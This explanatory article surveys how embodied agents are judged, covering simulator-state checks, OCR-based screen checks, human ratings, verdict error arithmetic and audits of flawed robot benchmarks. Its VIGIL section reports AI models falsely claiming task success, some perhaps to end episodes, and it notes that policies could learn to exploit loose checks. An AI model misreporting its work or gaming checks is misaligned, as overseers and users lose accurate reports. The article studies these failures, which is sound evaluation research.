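# Ground-truth, programmatic and human evaluation of embodied agents

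## What are the three ways of judging an agent, and what can go wrong with a verdict?

An embodied agent is an AI system that acts in a physical or simulated environment. It may be a robot arm on a workbench, or a program that plays a video game by looking at the screen and operating the keyboard and mouse. To test one, researchers give it an instruction in ordinary language, start it from a set state, and let it act until it stops or time runs out. Each attempt is called an episode. A person or a program then judges whether the agent fulfilled the instruction, and the agent's success rate is the share of episodes with a verdict of success.

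There are three common ways to reach that verdict. Take the instruction "collect wood" in a survival game.

A ground-truth check is a rule that reads the simulator's internal state, without needing a picture. For example, the simulator keeps a list of what the character carries, so the rule can return success once the character has more wood than it had at the start.

A programmatic check is a rule based only on the screen and the agent's keyboard and mouse actions. For example, many games print a short message when the player picks something up. The rule can use optical character recognition (OCR), which converts images of text into text, to scan the frames for that message and return success when it appears.

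In a human rating, one person who knows the instruction watches the agent, usually on video, and judges whether it succeeded or failed. For example, the rater might watch the agent walk up to a tree and chop.

The three ways of judging can disagree about the same episode. Suppose the agent chases a deer, runs over a log on the ground and picks it up by accident. The wood count rises and the message appears, so both rules return success. But a person watching the video may well say the agent was hunting rather than collecting wood.

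### Where the division comes from

This three-way division comes from Google DeepMind's SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) project. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that follows short instructions in many different 3D worlds, mostly ones it can complete in about ten seconds. Some of those worlds were DeepMind's own research environments, which could report where every object was. The others were commercial games, whose developers had no reason to build in a check for whether a player had followed an arbitrary instruction. For two games with a lot of on-screen text, the space exploration game No Man's Sky and the Norse-themed survival game Valheim, the researchers wrote checks based on optical character recognition (OCR), including one for "collect wood" in Valheim. Where there was no automatic signal,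 people who had played the game for at least 16 hours judged the agent.

Even with access to the game's state, some instructions would have been hard to check with a program. The report's examples include "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot" and asking the agent to try a leap across a chasm. A game has no variable for a pile that marks a spot, and it prints no message when one appears. Somebody could write a rule about the distances between rocks, but they would need another rule for every other instruction a user might think of.

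The resulting task set was large for its time, with 1,485 unique tasks in 7 environments. The researchers sorted the tasks into 9 skill categories, including movement ("look up"), navigation ("go to your ship"), gathering resources and handling objects.

The follow-up report from DeepMind's SIMA Team, *SIMA 2* (2025), names the three types of evaluation explicitly and lists which environments use each:

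| How SIMA 2's developers judge episodes | Environments |
|---|---|
| Ground-truth check | Construction Lab, Playhouse, WorldLab, Minecraft (through the MineDojo benchmark) |
| Programmatic check | ASKA, Space Engineers |
| Programmatic check for some instructions, human rating for others | Goat Simulator 3, Hydroneer, No Man's Sky, Satisfactory, Valheim, Wobbly Life |

Minecraft is also a commercial game, but other researchers had already built a platform that gives access to its state. The division is therefore between environments with such access and those without, which only roughly matches the division between research software and commercial games. In the six games with both methods, people judge the instructions that are hard to write a rule for. A game's human-rated and automatic success rates therefore cover different sets of instructions, so one can't be used to check the other.

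Judging from the screen is older than SIMA. In late 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a collection of a thousand games and browser tasks that needed no access to a program's internals or source code. Hesse, Schulman and colleagues, introducing a successor at OpenAI, wrote that Universe environments were often unreliable, partly because game state had to be detected from the screen.

Here "programmatic" always means screen-based, and "checker" covers both ground-truth and programmatic rules. A ground-truth check is also a program, and *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses "programmatic" for tasks that a program can score from Minecraft's internal state. *SIMA 2* borrows 50 of these tasks and classes them as ground-truth evaluation.

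*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 ways of scoring robot behaviour and classifies them differently, by who or what supplies the judgement. It puts both kinds of checker in one family, rules. The other families are people, learned judges (trained models that give the verdict) and signals from inside the agent's own model. Overall, it finds that as verdicts become easier to produce and more plentiful, a high score becomes weaker evidence about the task.

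### Why researchers do not just score predictions

Many of these agents learn by imitating recordings of people. A possible shortcut is to measure how well an agent predicts the next human action in held-out recordings, without running any episodes.

Abi Raad and colleagues found that this score correlates at most weakly with actual performance beyond the most basic skills. An earlier DeepMind report, *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), explains why. The score gives every action the same weight, so doing nothing for one time step counts as much as grasping an object, and an episode contains many time steps in which the agent does nothing. In a T-shaped maze, the only action that matters is the turn at the junction, which barely affects the average.

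A low prediction error on recorded demonstrations does not guarantee that a robot will succeed at its task. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained several policies (learned programs that pick the robot's actions) to put a green ball in a basket, and compared their prediction errors on 25 held-back demonstrations with the results of 930 real attempts. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. That comparison is a little unfair, because Cowling scored some policies over more future steps than others. But two policies scored over the same number of steps had nearly equal errors after training on 200 demonstrations, 4.98 and 5.11, while their success rates were 38% and 73%. Almost all of the difference came from attempts in which the arm never left its rest position. Held-back demonstrations cannot reveal that failure, because the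 demonstrator always moved.

### How a verdict can be wrong

Someone has to decide what counts as fulfilling an instruction before anyone can call a verdict wrong. In the case of the log, that means deciding what counts as collecting wood. Abi Raad and colleagues set a strict standard by telling raters to fail an episode in which the agent did irrelevant things first, even if it then completed the task. Such choices can change scores. For *SIMA 2*, the developers made many programmatic checks stricter and added more chains of tasks, and the older SIMA agent, itself unchanged, scored lower as a result.

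Once the standard is fixed, a verdict can be wrong in two ways. A false success is an episode judged a success although the agent did not fulfil the instruction, and a false failure is one judged a failure although the agent did fulfil it.

Two rates describe how often a judge, human or automatic, avoids these errors. Sensitivity is the share of true successes that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of true failures that it rejects. If an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 episodes, and a judge accepts 36 of the 40 successes and rejects 54 of the 60 failures, its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9.

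Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It is a better summary than the share of correct verdicts because agents often fail most of their episodes. If an agent fails 95% of its episodes, a judge that rejects every episode is right 95% of the time. But the judge's sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

The average hides whether a judge mistakes failures for successes or successes for failures. Wan and colleagues want developers to report the two errors separately because they have different consequences. When researchers use a judge to choose training data, a false success trains the agent on a failed attempt, whereas a false failure only discards a usable example.

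Coverage is the share of the instructions one cares about that a method can judge at all. A checker that makes no errors on "collect wood" still cannot judge the pile of rocks. *MineDojo* lists 1,581 tasks that can be scored from Minecraft's state and another 1,560, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside, that have no easily automated success criterion. The proportion would be different for another list of tasks.

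Reliability is how often a method gives the same verdict when the same judge or a different one re-examines an episode. Human raters do not always agree, so the SIMA developers collect five ratings per video.

A highly reliable verdict can still be wrong. A fixed rule always returns the same answer for the same recorded state, so a bad rule will accept the accidental log every time. Raters can also share a mistake. If the camera never showed the agent dropping the wood, all five may wrongly agree that it succeeded. Adding raters helps against one person's careless slip but does little about an error that everyone makes.

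This also complicates measuring sensitivity and specificity, which requires episodes with known right answers. Those answers almost always come from people, and Wan and colleagues found that researchers report these people's error rate far less often than an automatic judge's agreement with them. When a checker and a rater disagree, the rater may be wrong.

A correct verdict can still mislead if the task was poor. Abi Raad and colleagues give the example of a scene with a knife, a cutting board and a carrot. An agent may cut the carrot because there is little else to do there, so a correct verdict of "success" doesn't show whether it understood the instruction. To measure this, they trained a version of their agent without language input. On one set of No Man's Sky tasks, this version succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 34% for the full agent.

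### What the errors do to a success rate

One might hope that false successes and false failures cancel out over many episodes. In general they do not. Write p for the true success rate. True successes make up a share p of all episodes, and the judge accepts a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. True failures make up the remaining 1 − p, and the judge wrongly accepts a fraction equal to 1 − specificity. Adding the two gives

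measured rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive this in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* for language models that grade written answers, but the derivation does not depend on who the judge is or what the episodes contain.

A judge with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.9 accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures. This level is realistic, since the annotators in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reached close to 90% balanced accuracy on a set of reference episodes. If a weak agent with a true success rate of 10% attempts 100 episodes, the judge accepts 9 of the 10 successes and 9 of the 90 failures, so the measured rate is 18%. For a strong agent with a true rate of 80%, the judge accepts 72 of the 80 successes and 2 of the 20 failures, so the measured rate is 74%. The judge's errors overstate the weak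 agent's success rate and understate the strong agent's, which shrinks the gap between them from 70 points to 56.

The measured gap between any two agents is the true gap multiplied by the judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.8 here. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that statisticians call this quantity Youden's J. When it is 0, the verdicts carry no information and every agent gets the same score.

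Whether a judge overstates or understates an agent's success rate depends on the balance between the two kinds of error. When sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the errors cancel out at a true success rate of 50%. Lee and colleagues consider a more lenient judge, with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, for which the errors cancel out at 75%. That judge overstates the success rate of every agent below 75%.

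The same arithmetic matters to anyone who wants to use the accepted episodes, for instance as training data. Of the 18 episodes that the judge accepted from the weak agent, 9 were failures, compared with only 2 of the 74 it accepted from the strong agent. So a judge can be decent by most standards and still accept as many failures as successes, simply because the agent rarely succeeds.

If sensitivity and specificity are known, one can run the formula backwards:

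p = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This correction turns the 18% back into 10% and the 74% back into 80%. Lee and colleagues trace it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. In practice, researchers have to estimate both rates from a sample of episodes with trusted labels. When Youden's J is small, dividing by it magnifies any errors in those estimates.

All of this assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both agents. If it is, and Youden's J is above 0, the better agent still scores higher on average, but by a smaller margin. If the judge's accuracy differs between the agents, their order can flip. Suppose one agent truly succeeds 40% of the time and another 30%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 on both. Its specificity is 0.9 on the better agent but only 0.7 on the worse one, whose failures look more like successes. The worse agent then gets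 a measured success rate of 48%, compared with 42% for the better one.

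## What can a check on simulator state detect, and where does it go wrong?

Abi Raad and colleagues describe a ground-truth check as a highly reliable signal of success. The check reads exact numbers, but its sensitivity and specificity also depend on the rule that someone writes to turn those numbers into a verdict. Two audits from 2026 found dozens of tasks in which the rule and the instruction disagree.

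### Building a check

A simulator stores the scene as a long list of numbers, or state variables. They give the position and orientation of each object, how far each drawer has opened, and which surfaces touch and how hard they press. A predicate is a condition on these variables that is either true or false. Most checks combine a few common types:

- Position: the shoe's centre is within 5 cm of the mat's centre.
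- Contact: the plate touches the table.
- Containment: the apple's centre lies inside an invisible box around the bowl.
- Possession: both of the robot's fingers press on the cup or, in a game, the character's inventory includes it.

Almost every predicate needs a threshold, because a robot never puts an object in exactly the right place.

The check also needs a rule for when the verdict becomes final. *EmbodiedEval* (Cheng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical rule for its benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing agents. After each action, the program tests the task's predicates on the new state. The episode ends as a success if all of them are true, and as a failure if the agent picks a wrong answer to a question or uses up its 24 steps. The robot benchmarks below also stop at the first success. A success in any of these benchmarks therefore means only that the conditions held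 at some moment.

Take "lift the green cube", one of the instructions in SIMA's research environments. The obvious rule returns success once the cube is high enough. To write it as code, a developer has to decide:

- What to measure the height from. The centre of a 6 cm cube is already 3 cm above the table, so the starting height is a better reference than the table.
- How high is high enough. One lifting check that Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRUA*, examined requires more than 10 cm. Most people would probably call 8 cm a lift.
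- Whether the robot has to hold the cube. If not, knocking it into the air counts.
- How long the cube has to stay up.
- What happens if the robot lifts the red cube first.
- How much time the robot gets.

The finished rule might return success if, within 30 seconds, the cube has spent one full second at least 10 cm above its starting height with both fingers pressing on it, and the robot has not touched another cube. The rule would still return failure for a robot that lifts the cube on the back of its hand, because the fingers never press on it. Each extra condition can only turn successes into failures, so developers who add conditions to prevent false successes risk creating false failures.

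### What exact state makes possible

Some facts are easy to read from the state but hard to see on video. One of SIMA's instructions is "attach a connector point to the top of the large block". A viewer might not be able to tell whether the connector has attached or is just resting there, but the simulator can record the connection.

Simulator state also allows much stricter tests of whether the agent understood the instruction. Abi Raad and colleagues put distractor objects in many scenes and fail the episode as soon as the agent interacts with one, even if it might have completed the task later. Without this rule, an agent told to lift a green cube would eventually pass by grabbing every object in turn. In other tests, they give the agent one goal and then interrupt it with another to see whether it switches. These checks are fast enough that the team uses some of them to track progress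 during training.

A check can also depend on things the agent cannot perceive, as Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) note about simulator predicates in *When the World Is the Test Suite*. Chu and colleagues give the example of a simulated kitchen tap with two hinges. Only one hinge counts towards success, and the robot's sensors do not reveal its position.

### Why a successful demonstration does not validate a check

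Developers commonly test a check by running it on an expert demonstration. RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots, uses a starting scene only if a scripted expert that starts there passes the check.

Testing the check on expert demonstrations is sensible, since it removes scenes in which even the expert fails. But it only shows that the check accepts one way of doing the task. A rule that returned success for every possible state would pass too. Learned policies stop early and find other solutions, whereas the expert always finishes the task in the way the developer imagined. Its demonstrations therefore cannot expose a check that accepts unfinished work or rejects other valid solutions.

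### The SimAudit study

In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used large language models (LLMs) to search for errors in states that experts never reach. They applied their tool, SimAudit, to 142 tasks from three benchmarks: RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 (kitchen tasks) and RoboDojo (robot manipulation in simulation and the real world).

SimAudit has four stages. In the "read" stage, an LLM agent reads only the instruction and writes down what it requires, then reads only the code and writes down what the check accepts. For example, one task is to place an object on a stand. The check returns success if the object is no more than 3 cm to the side of the stand and both grippers have received the command to open. It does not test the object's height or whether the object touches the stand.

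In the "guess" stage, the agent proposes up to four states that the check would misjudge. For the stand, one guess was that the robot could pass the check while still holding the object in the air above the stand.

In the "stage" phase, the agent writes a short program that creates the state in the unmodified simulator, using the robot's own motions where possible. In this case, the robot picked up a computer mouse, carried it over the stand and received the command to open its gripper. The check returned success on the next physics step, before the fingers had moved. The episode ended with the mouse still in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand.

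In the "review" stage, a separate vision-language model uses images from several cameras to check whether the verdict is wrong. The model is not given the code, so the code's logic can't influence it. It also rejects states that could not occur in a real episode, such as an object floating without support.

The agent proposed 568 cases, and the check returned the predicted verdict in 183 of them. The reviewer rejected about two-thirds of those 183. After removing duplicates, Song and colleagues were left with 61 distinct defects in 49 tasks, about a third of the tasks they audited. Of these defects, 40 were false successes and 21 were false failures.

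Two human annotators independently confirmed all 61 reported defects. They also checked 50 of the rejected cases and found no real defects, so the reported ones are very likely genuine. The number of remaining defects is unknown because the agent made at most four guesses per task, so 61 is best read as a minimum. The audit took an average of $0.78 in LLM costs and 18 minutes per task.

Song and colleagues assign each defect one main cause:

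| Cause | Defects | Type of error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 17 | False success | "Shake bottle" passes when the robot lifts the bottle 3 cm without shaking it |
| Proxy signal | 16 | 10 false successes, 6 false failures | The check reads the command sent to the gripper, so an object counts as released while the robot still holds it |
| Unstated requirement | 15 | False failure | The robot picks up two bottles as instructed, but fails because they are not at the centre of the table |
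| Loose geometry | 10 | False success | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it |
| Transient success | 3 | False success | A stack of three blocks passes while it is toppling |

Relying on the gripper command causes both false successes and false failures, because RoboTwin treats a gripper as open only if the command is above 0.8. In one task, the robot had put a cup on its coaster and moved its arm away, but the check kept returning failure because the last gripper command was 0.7.

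Reporting success too early is not always a serious error. RoboTwin had ten defects in which the check returned success while the robot still held the object. When Song and colleagues let those episodes continue and opened the gripper, the object ended up in the right place every time. But a robot that never lets go would also pass the check, and its recorded episode would look the same.

Flawed checks can lower measured success rates as well as raise them, and the three benchmarks differ in which error is more common. In RoboCasa365, 17 of the 18 defects are false successes. Many come from shared code that tests only contact and horizontal distance, so every task that uses it has the same loose tolerance. In RoboDojo, 9 of the 12 defects are false failures, often because the check requires a particular orientation even when nobody could see the difference. For example, it rejects a digit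 8 turned upside down. RoboTwin has 20 false successes and 11 false failures.

### What happens after repair

Song and colleagues first corrected the checks' measurements, for example by reading the force between the fingers and the object instead of the gripper command. They then added missing conditions and removed those that the instruction does not mention. Finally, they required success to last for one second. To make sure the repaired checks were not too strict, they ran the scripted experts again, and the checks accepted 1,233 expert episodes.

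They then ran published robot policies and scored the same episodes with both the old and new checks. Across all 50 RoboTwin tasks, the verdict changed in 3.1% to 5.6% of episodes, depending on the policy, and success rates fell by 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points. On RoboCasa365, no verdicts changed for two of the six policies, and up to 6.1% changed for the other four. On RoboDojo, where the old checks were too strict, every success rate rose. The largest change was for VPP, with 9.1% of verdicts changed and a success rate that rose from 30.0% to 39.1%.

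On RoboDojo and RoboCasa365, the researchers re-scored only tasks in which they had already found a defect, so the share over all RoboDojo tasks is presumably lower than that 9.1%.

The policies kept the same order on all three benchmarks, but only narrowly on RoboDojo, where the leading policy's advantage over VPP shrank from 5.5 points to 0.9. With 11 tasks and ten layouts of each, a 0.9-point lead is about one episode.

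The averages also hide large errors on single tasks. In "click bell", the simulator reports contact across an air gap of up to 2 cm, so a robot could pass without touching the bell. After the repair, one policy kept all its successes, another's success rate fell from 95% to 20%, and a third lost all of them. The old check's specificity therefore differed greatly between policies, which can let a worse agent rank above a better one. A policy trained with such a check as its reward could also learn to exploit the gap.

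### A manual audit of seven benchmarks

Some methods make a robot policy faster by approximating its computations. This adds no capability, yet on some tasks the faster versions scored higher than the original. To find out why, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and Better?*, plotted the paths of objects against the region each check accepts, read the code, and watched videos where something looked wrong. They found 22 bugs and 4 design limitations across seven benchmarks.

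Nine of the bugs are mismatches between the instruction, the demonstrations and the check. In one task, the robot has to put a shoe on a mat. The toe points left at the end of every demonstration, and the check requires this, although this isn't in the instruction. After Chen and colleagues removed the requirement, the original policy's success rate rose from 65% to 74%, while that of one of the faster versions rose only from 68% to 69%.

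Six bugs arise before the robot moves. In LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that varies the tasks of the older LIBERO benchmark, the task loader took instructions from outdated file names. In one case, the policy received an instruction to turn the stove on, but the check required the stove to be off. Correcting such instructions raised the original policy's success rate on one group of tasks from 0.4% to 53.2%. In a RoboCasa task, the robot has to carry drinkware from one counter to another, but RoboCasa sometimes chose the same counter for both, so the episode counted as a success from the start. Excluding those scenes reduced the success rate from 20% to 0%.

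The other seven bugs make it hard to repeat an evaluation. For example, two runs with the same random seed can have different instructions or scenes. In RoboCasa, researchers can save a successful state, reload it and see it marked as a failure, because the check uses target positions from a newly generated scene. A fixed rule gives the same result for the same recorded state only if the recording includes everything the rule reads.

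The design limitations are harder to fix, because the program does what its developers intended. One is the choice of threshold. In a scanning task, the robot has to line up an object with a scanner, and the instruction gives no reason to prefer a tolerance of 25 mm or 50 mm. At 25 mm, a faster version of the policy succeeded more often than the original (36% versus 31%), but at 50 mm the original succeeded more often (58% versus 50%).

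A check can also read the simulator's state correctly but be a poor guide to what would happen in the real world, because the simulated physics is unrealistic. In one task, the robot had to place a fan that weighed only 10 g, so it could hold the fan by its edge. With the weight corrected to 600 g, such a grip could slip. The original policy's success rate fell slightly, from 40% to 38%, but one faster version's fell from 61% to 33%.

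Unlike Song and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that corrections could change which policy came first. The two results need not conflict, because Chen and colleagues compared close variants of one policy on single tasks, which they chose partly because the scores seemed suspicious. Some of the reversals are also too small to mean much. On the LIBERO-PRO tasks, the original policy moved from joint last to first, but all four versions scored between 0.4% and 0.6% before the correction and between 52.2% and 53.2% after it. The fan task is better evidence, because a 21-point deficit became a 5-point lead.

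### How much this matters for a capable agent

As an agent succeeds more often, a larger share of its measured failures may be caused by the check rather than the agent. Chu and colleagues had a coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, control simulated robots by writing programs. The agent could not see the simulator's internal state or the success check. They then reviewed 413 failed episodes from three benchmarks and assigned each a main cause.

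In 79 episodes, the agent had completed the task as it understood it, but the check required something that the instruction did not state. In 14 of these, the agent pulled a drawer open by 62 to 136 mm, while the check required more than 140 mm. In another 19 episodes, the check contradicted the instruction. One instruction told the agent to put the left-hand moka pot on the stove, but the check tested for the right-hand one. Another episode required a 100 mm mug to fit into a 55 mm slot.

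Together these make up 24% of the failures. Of the rest, 100 were the agent's own errors and 75 came from physical limits, such as objects too wide for the gripper. In the remaining 140, the agent ran out of time or steps while dealing with undocumented behaviour, such as freezer doors that close by themselves.

Problems with the check were most common on LIBERO-PRO, where they accounted for 59 of 104 failures. The agent's success rate there was 87.0% over 800 episodes. If all 59 counted as successes, the rate would be about 94%.

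That is an upper limit, because some of the 79 cases are debatable. For example, a drawer pulled out 62 mm of a possible 160 mm is not obviously "open". In 17 of them, the agent's final inspection was less precise than the check, for example when it mistook a slightly open drawer for a closed one. One could fairly call those the agent's mistakes. The researchers also classified the episodes by reading the records of a single model, and they could not count false successes because they studied only failures.

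Agents trained on demonstrations can also meet an unstated requirement more easily than other agents. When Chu and colleagues replayed LIBERO's human demonstrations, the drawer typically ended up 156 mm open. A policy that imitates those demonstrations can learn to open the drawer almost fully without being told to, while an agent given only the instruction must guess how far to open it. Comparing the two therefore partly measures which agent has seen the demonstrations.

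### What the state cannot settle

Better rules would fix most of these defects. Other questions are difficult even with full access to the state.

An agent can follow some instructions without changing anything in the world that a program could check. One of SIMA's tasks in No Man's Sky is "compare the crafting cost of antimatter and antimatter housing", which an agent could do by looking at two menus. Building a pile of rocks does change the world, but somebody must first decide which arrangements count as a pile.

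Spoken answers raise a similar problem, because a simulator may store the colour of the sofa but cannot check whether a free-form sentence describes it correctly. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by having the agent choose from a list of written answers, so the program only has to compare the choice with the right one. But this changes the task, since recognising an answer is easier than producing one. It also rewards guessing. An agent that acted at random got 12% of the questions about objects and scenes right.

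Checks on simulator state also often ignore how the robot acted. In one RoboTwin task, the robot should pick up bottles and drop them into a bin. Chen and colleagues found an episode in which it knocked a bottle off the table and the bottle rolled into the accepted region. A rule that tests only final positions cannot distinguish this from picking up the bottle and dropping it in.

The simulator records how the bottle got there, so the researchers added a condition that the gripper must have been above the bin during the 250 milliseconds before the bottle entered. The original policy's success rate stayed at 24%, while the rates for the three faster versions fell from 26–28% to 22%. A check on simulator state can therefore test some aspects of how a task was done, but only if a developer has anticipated the shortcut. It isn't clear what the check should measure when the instruction is to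 do something "carefully".

### Whether the agent knows it has finished

An ordinary check also does not test whether the agent can detect its own success. If the episode ends automatically once the conditions hold, the agent never has to decide whether it has finished. This matters outside a simulator, where a household robot must stop by itself and should not report that it has turned off the oven when it has not.

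Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured this separately in *Done, But Not Sure* with a benchmark called VIGIL. It has 1,000 episodes in simulated houses, divided equally among eight types of task. The simplest only require the agent to point at an object or say whether a device is on, while the hardest involve several steps, such as moving an obstacle before using something behind it. The agent sees only a first-person camera image and gets no signal that an action has worked. To finish, it must submit a report with a status such as "success", "fail", "on" or "closed".

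Each episode gets two scores. World completion means that the goal condition holds at the end. Benchmark success also requires the agent's report to match the hidden state. An agent that honestly reports failure still doesn't earn a benchmark success.

Two of the 20 models show why it is useful to score reaching the goal separately from reporting it. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes, but their scores were 37.1% and 17.4% when a correct report was also required. When InternVL reached the goal but failed the stricter test, it was usually because it never reported. In 201 of the 399 episodes in which it reached the goal, it kept acting, mostly by moving around, until it ran out of steps.

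Other models had the opposite problem, with Claude Sonnet 4 making false reports in 69.9% of episodes and GPT-5.4 in 54.0%. The rate was 24.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall. Newer models have since replaced these, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents.

The difference between the two scores can be misleading by itself. For Claude Sonnet 4, it was only 4.1 points, mainly because the model rarely reached the goal and so had few successes to misreport.

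The label "false report" is also only as reliable as the hidden check behind it. When the task is to approach an object, for example, the agent must get within 1.5 metres. An agent that stops at 1.6 metres and reports success has made a false report by this rule, though a person might judge the task complete. Such near misses can't explain most of the results, however. Across the ten models the researchers studied most closely, between 65% and 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress. The agent may have misjudged the situation or reported success just to end the episode, and we can't tell which from the data.

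An agent can also fail because of the required answer format. RoboBrain2.5-4B kept the relevant object in view in 94.4% of the episodes that asked for the object's state, but its benchmark success on those episodes was 0% because it always answered "success" or "fail" instead of "on", "off", "open" or "closed".

Chen, Fang and colleagues also tested whether the reporting problems were a side effect of agents getting stuck. They reran the ten models with two extra signals, one for when an object was too far away to use and one for when something blocked the agent's path. Neither signal indicated whether the task was complete. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of reaching the goal rose by 13.9 points, and its benchmark success rose by 13.0 points. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but it more often ran out of steps without reporting, and its benchmark success rose by only 0.9 points. InternVL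 made over a third fewer blocked moves but failed to report about as often as before.

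## What can be judged from the text and pixels on the screen?

Commercial games such as Valheim keep a record of what the character carries, but researchers usually cannot read it, so they have to rely on programmatic checks.

### Building a check for "collect wood"

Abi Raad and colleagues scored "collect wood" in Valheim this way. The steps below show how a developer might write such a check. The screen position, wording and timings are examples, not SIMA's own.

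The developer first needs a starting point, such as a saved game in which the character stands near some trees. For SIMA, a script starts the game, clicks through the main menu and loads the save file. This takes longer than resetting a research environment, and the game may not restore exactly the same situation every time.

Next, the developer chooses which part of the screen to read. Suppose the game displays a small message near the top left corner for each pickup. Cropping every frame to that corner makes optical character recognition (OCR) faster and excludes text elsewhere that could be mistaken for a pickup message. For example, many games label an object when the player looks at it, so the word "wood" might appear in the middle of the screen while the log is still on the ground.

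The program then compares the recognised text with the expected message. If it requires an exact match, it will miss frames in which OCR reads "w0od", with a zero. The developer could allow one wrong character, but then "food" would match too. Searching for "wood" anywhere in the text would also match Valheim's "fine wood" and "core wood", so the developer has to decide whether those count.

We also can't tell from the message how the agent got the wood. In the earlier example, an agent chasing a deer picked up a log by running over it. To help rule out such accidents, the check could require, for example, that the agent pressed the attack button, which swings its axe, within the ten seconds before the message. This would reject the accident, unless the agent was swinging at the deer, but it would also reject an agent that deliberately picked up loose wood.

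Pixel colours can help where there is no text. If the instruction is "equip the axe", the check could test whether the axe's slot at the edge of the screen has changed to the colour that marks a selected item.

Finally, the check needs a time limit. A long limit gives an agent that wanders aimlessly more chances to run over a log, while a short one fails agents that were about to succeed. Some of the limits in *SIMA 2* are only three seconds, and even experienced human players often missed them because they weren't paying attention at the start, the connection lagged, or they fumbled with the controls. *SIMA 2* therefore reports human success rates both with and without the time limits.

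### What SIMA scored from the screen

Abi Raad and colleagues used OCR to score the first SIMA agent on tasks such as "mine carbon", "use the analysis visor" and "open the exosuit menu" in No Man's Sky, and "collect raspberries", "use the workbench" and "cook food" in Valheim. Some checks also required particular key presses or mouse actions. The researchers valued these checks because they were cheap and did not depend on anyone's opinion. Their other games had much less on-screen text, so OCR could score only a very narrow range of behaviour in them.

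Some checks needed only the agent's actions. The researchers showed the agent a still image from a game with an instruction such as "jump" and tested whether it pressed the right key, so they did not have to load the game. The results were a useful early signal but did not reliably predict success on longer tasks.

*SIMA 2*'s developers added rules about pixel colours and actions, and often increased the number of programmatic tasks tenfold or more. Somebody still has to write each rule by hand.

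These checks also work on old recordings. *SIMA 2*'s developers ran their checks over recordings of people playing, found the moments when a player had completed a goal, and turned those moments into new training tasks. A ground-truth check works on a recording only if it includes the simulator's state as well as the video.

### How a misread frame becomes a false success

A check that runs OCR on every frame has many chances to misread one. The following numbers are invented to illustrate how quickly those chances add up.

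Suppose the agent never collects any wood, but in 1% of frames OCR misreads something on the screen as the pickup message. Suppose also that each frame is independent of the others. An episode has 300 frames, which is ten seconds at 30 frames per second. If a single matching frame is enough for success, the probability of a false success is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

OCR is right in 99% of frames, but the check's specificity is 5%, so an agent that failed every episode would have a measured success rate of about 95%.

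Now suppose the check requires three matching frames in a row. Three given frames all match with probability 0.01³, or one in a million, and a run could start at any of 298 frames, so the probability of a false success falls to about 0.03%.

The stricter rule also misses more real messages. Suppose the message is on screen for three frames and OCR reads each one correctly 90% of the time. All three readings are correct with probability 0.9³, or 73%, so the check misses more than a quarter of real successes. A compromise is to require two matches within any three consecutive frames:

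| Frames that must match | False success in a failed episode | Chance of catching a three-frame message |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 95% | 99.9% |
| Two out of three consecutive | 6% | 97% |
| Three in a row | 0.03% | 73% |

Detection depends heavily on how long the message stays on screen. If it lasts for ten frames instead of three, the strictest rule detects it 99.5% of the time.

In reality, misreadings are correlated, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. If a branch behind the text makes "food" look like "wood" in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. Suppose OCR still misreads 1% of frames, but always in runs of ten. An average episode then has 0.3 runs, and about 26% of episodes have at least one. Every run is long enough to satisfy any of the three rules, so they all have a false success rate of about 26%. Waiting for more frames filters out brief misreadings,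 but not those that last as long as the scene does.

Missed messages cluster for the same reason. White text over snow may be unreadable the whole time it is on screen, and then even the most lenient rule fails to detect it.

### The stricter rules in SIMA 2

Originally, a check could return success as soon as it detected the text once. In *SIMA 2*, the text must stay on screen for several seconds in tasks where this makes sense. This gives some protection against misreadings, but the developers' stated reason is that they want the agent to act on purpose, and an agent that knows it has finished should pause. For example, if the task is "open the exosuit menu", an agent that presses keys at random may open the menu and close it a moment later, which only the old rule would count as a success.

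Requiring the text to persist is less useful for "collect wood". A pickup message typically disappears after a fixed time, whatever the agent does, so the agent that ran over a log would still pass.

A rule that checks the screen over three seconds can't require every frame to be read correctly. At 30 frames per second, that is 90 frames, and if each is read correctly 90% of the time, the chance of getting all 90 right is less than 0.01%. The check must either read only a few frames per second or tolerate some misread frames.

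A second change, made only for some tasks, limits how many actions the agent may take after completing the task. This can catch the accidental log, because an agent chasing a deer keeps running after the message appears. The limit tests whether the agent recognises that it has finished, which the VIGIL benchmark tested by asking for a report.

But an agent can have good reasons to keep moving. A monster may attack it, or it may keep gathering wood because "collect wood" doesn't specify how much. The limit also affects comparisons between agents. *SIMA 2*'s developers added training examples of doing nothing after a task is complete, so that the agent would stay still. Knowing when to stop is a skill, but an agent without such training could do worse on these tasks even if it is equally good at finding wood.

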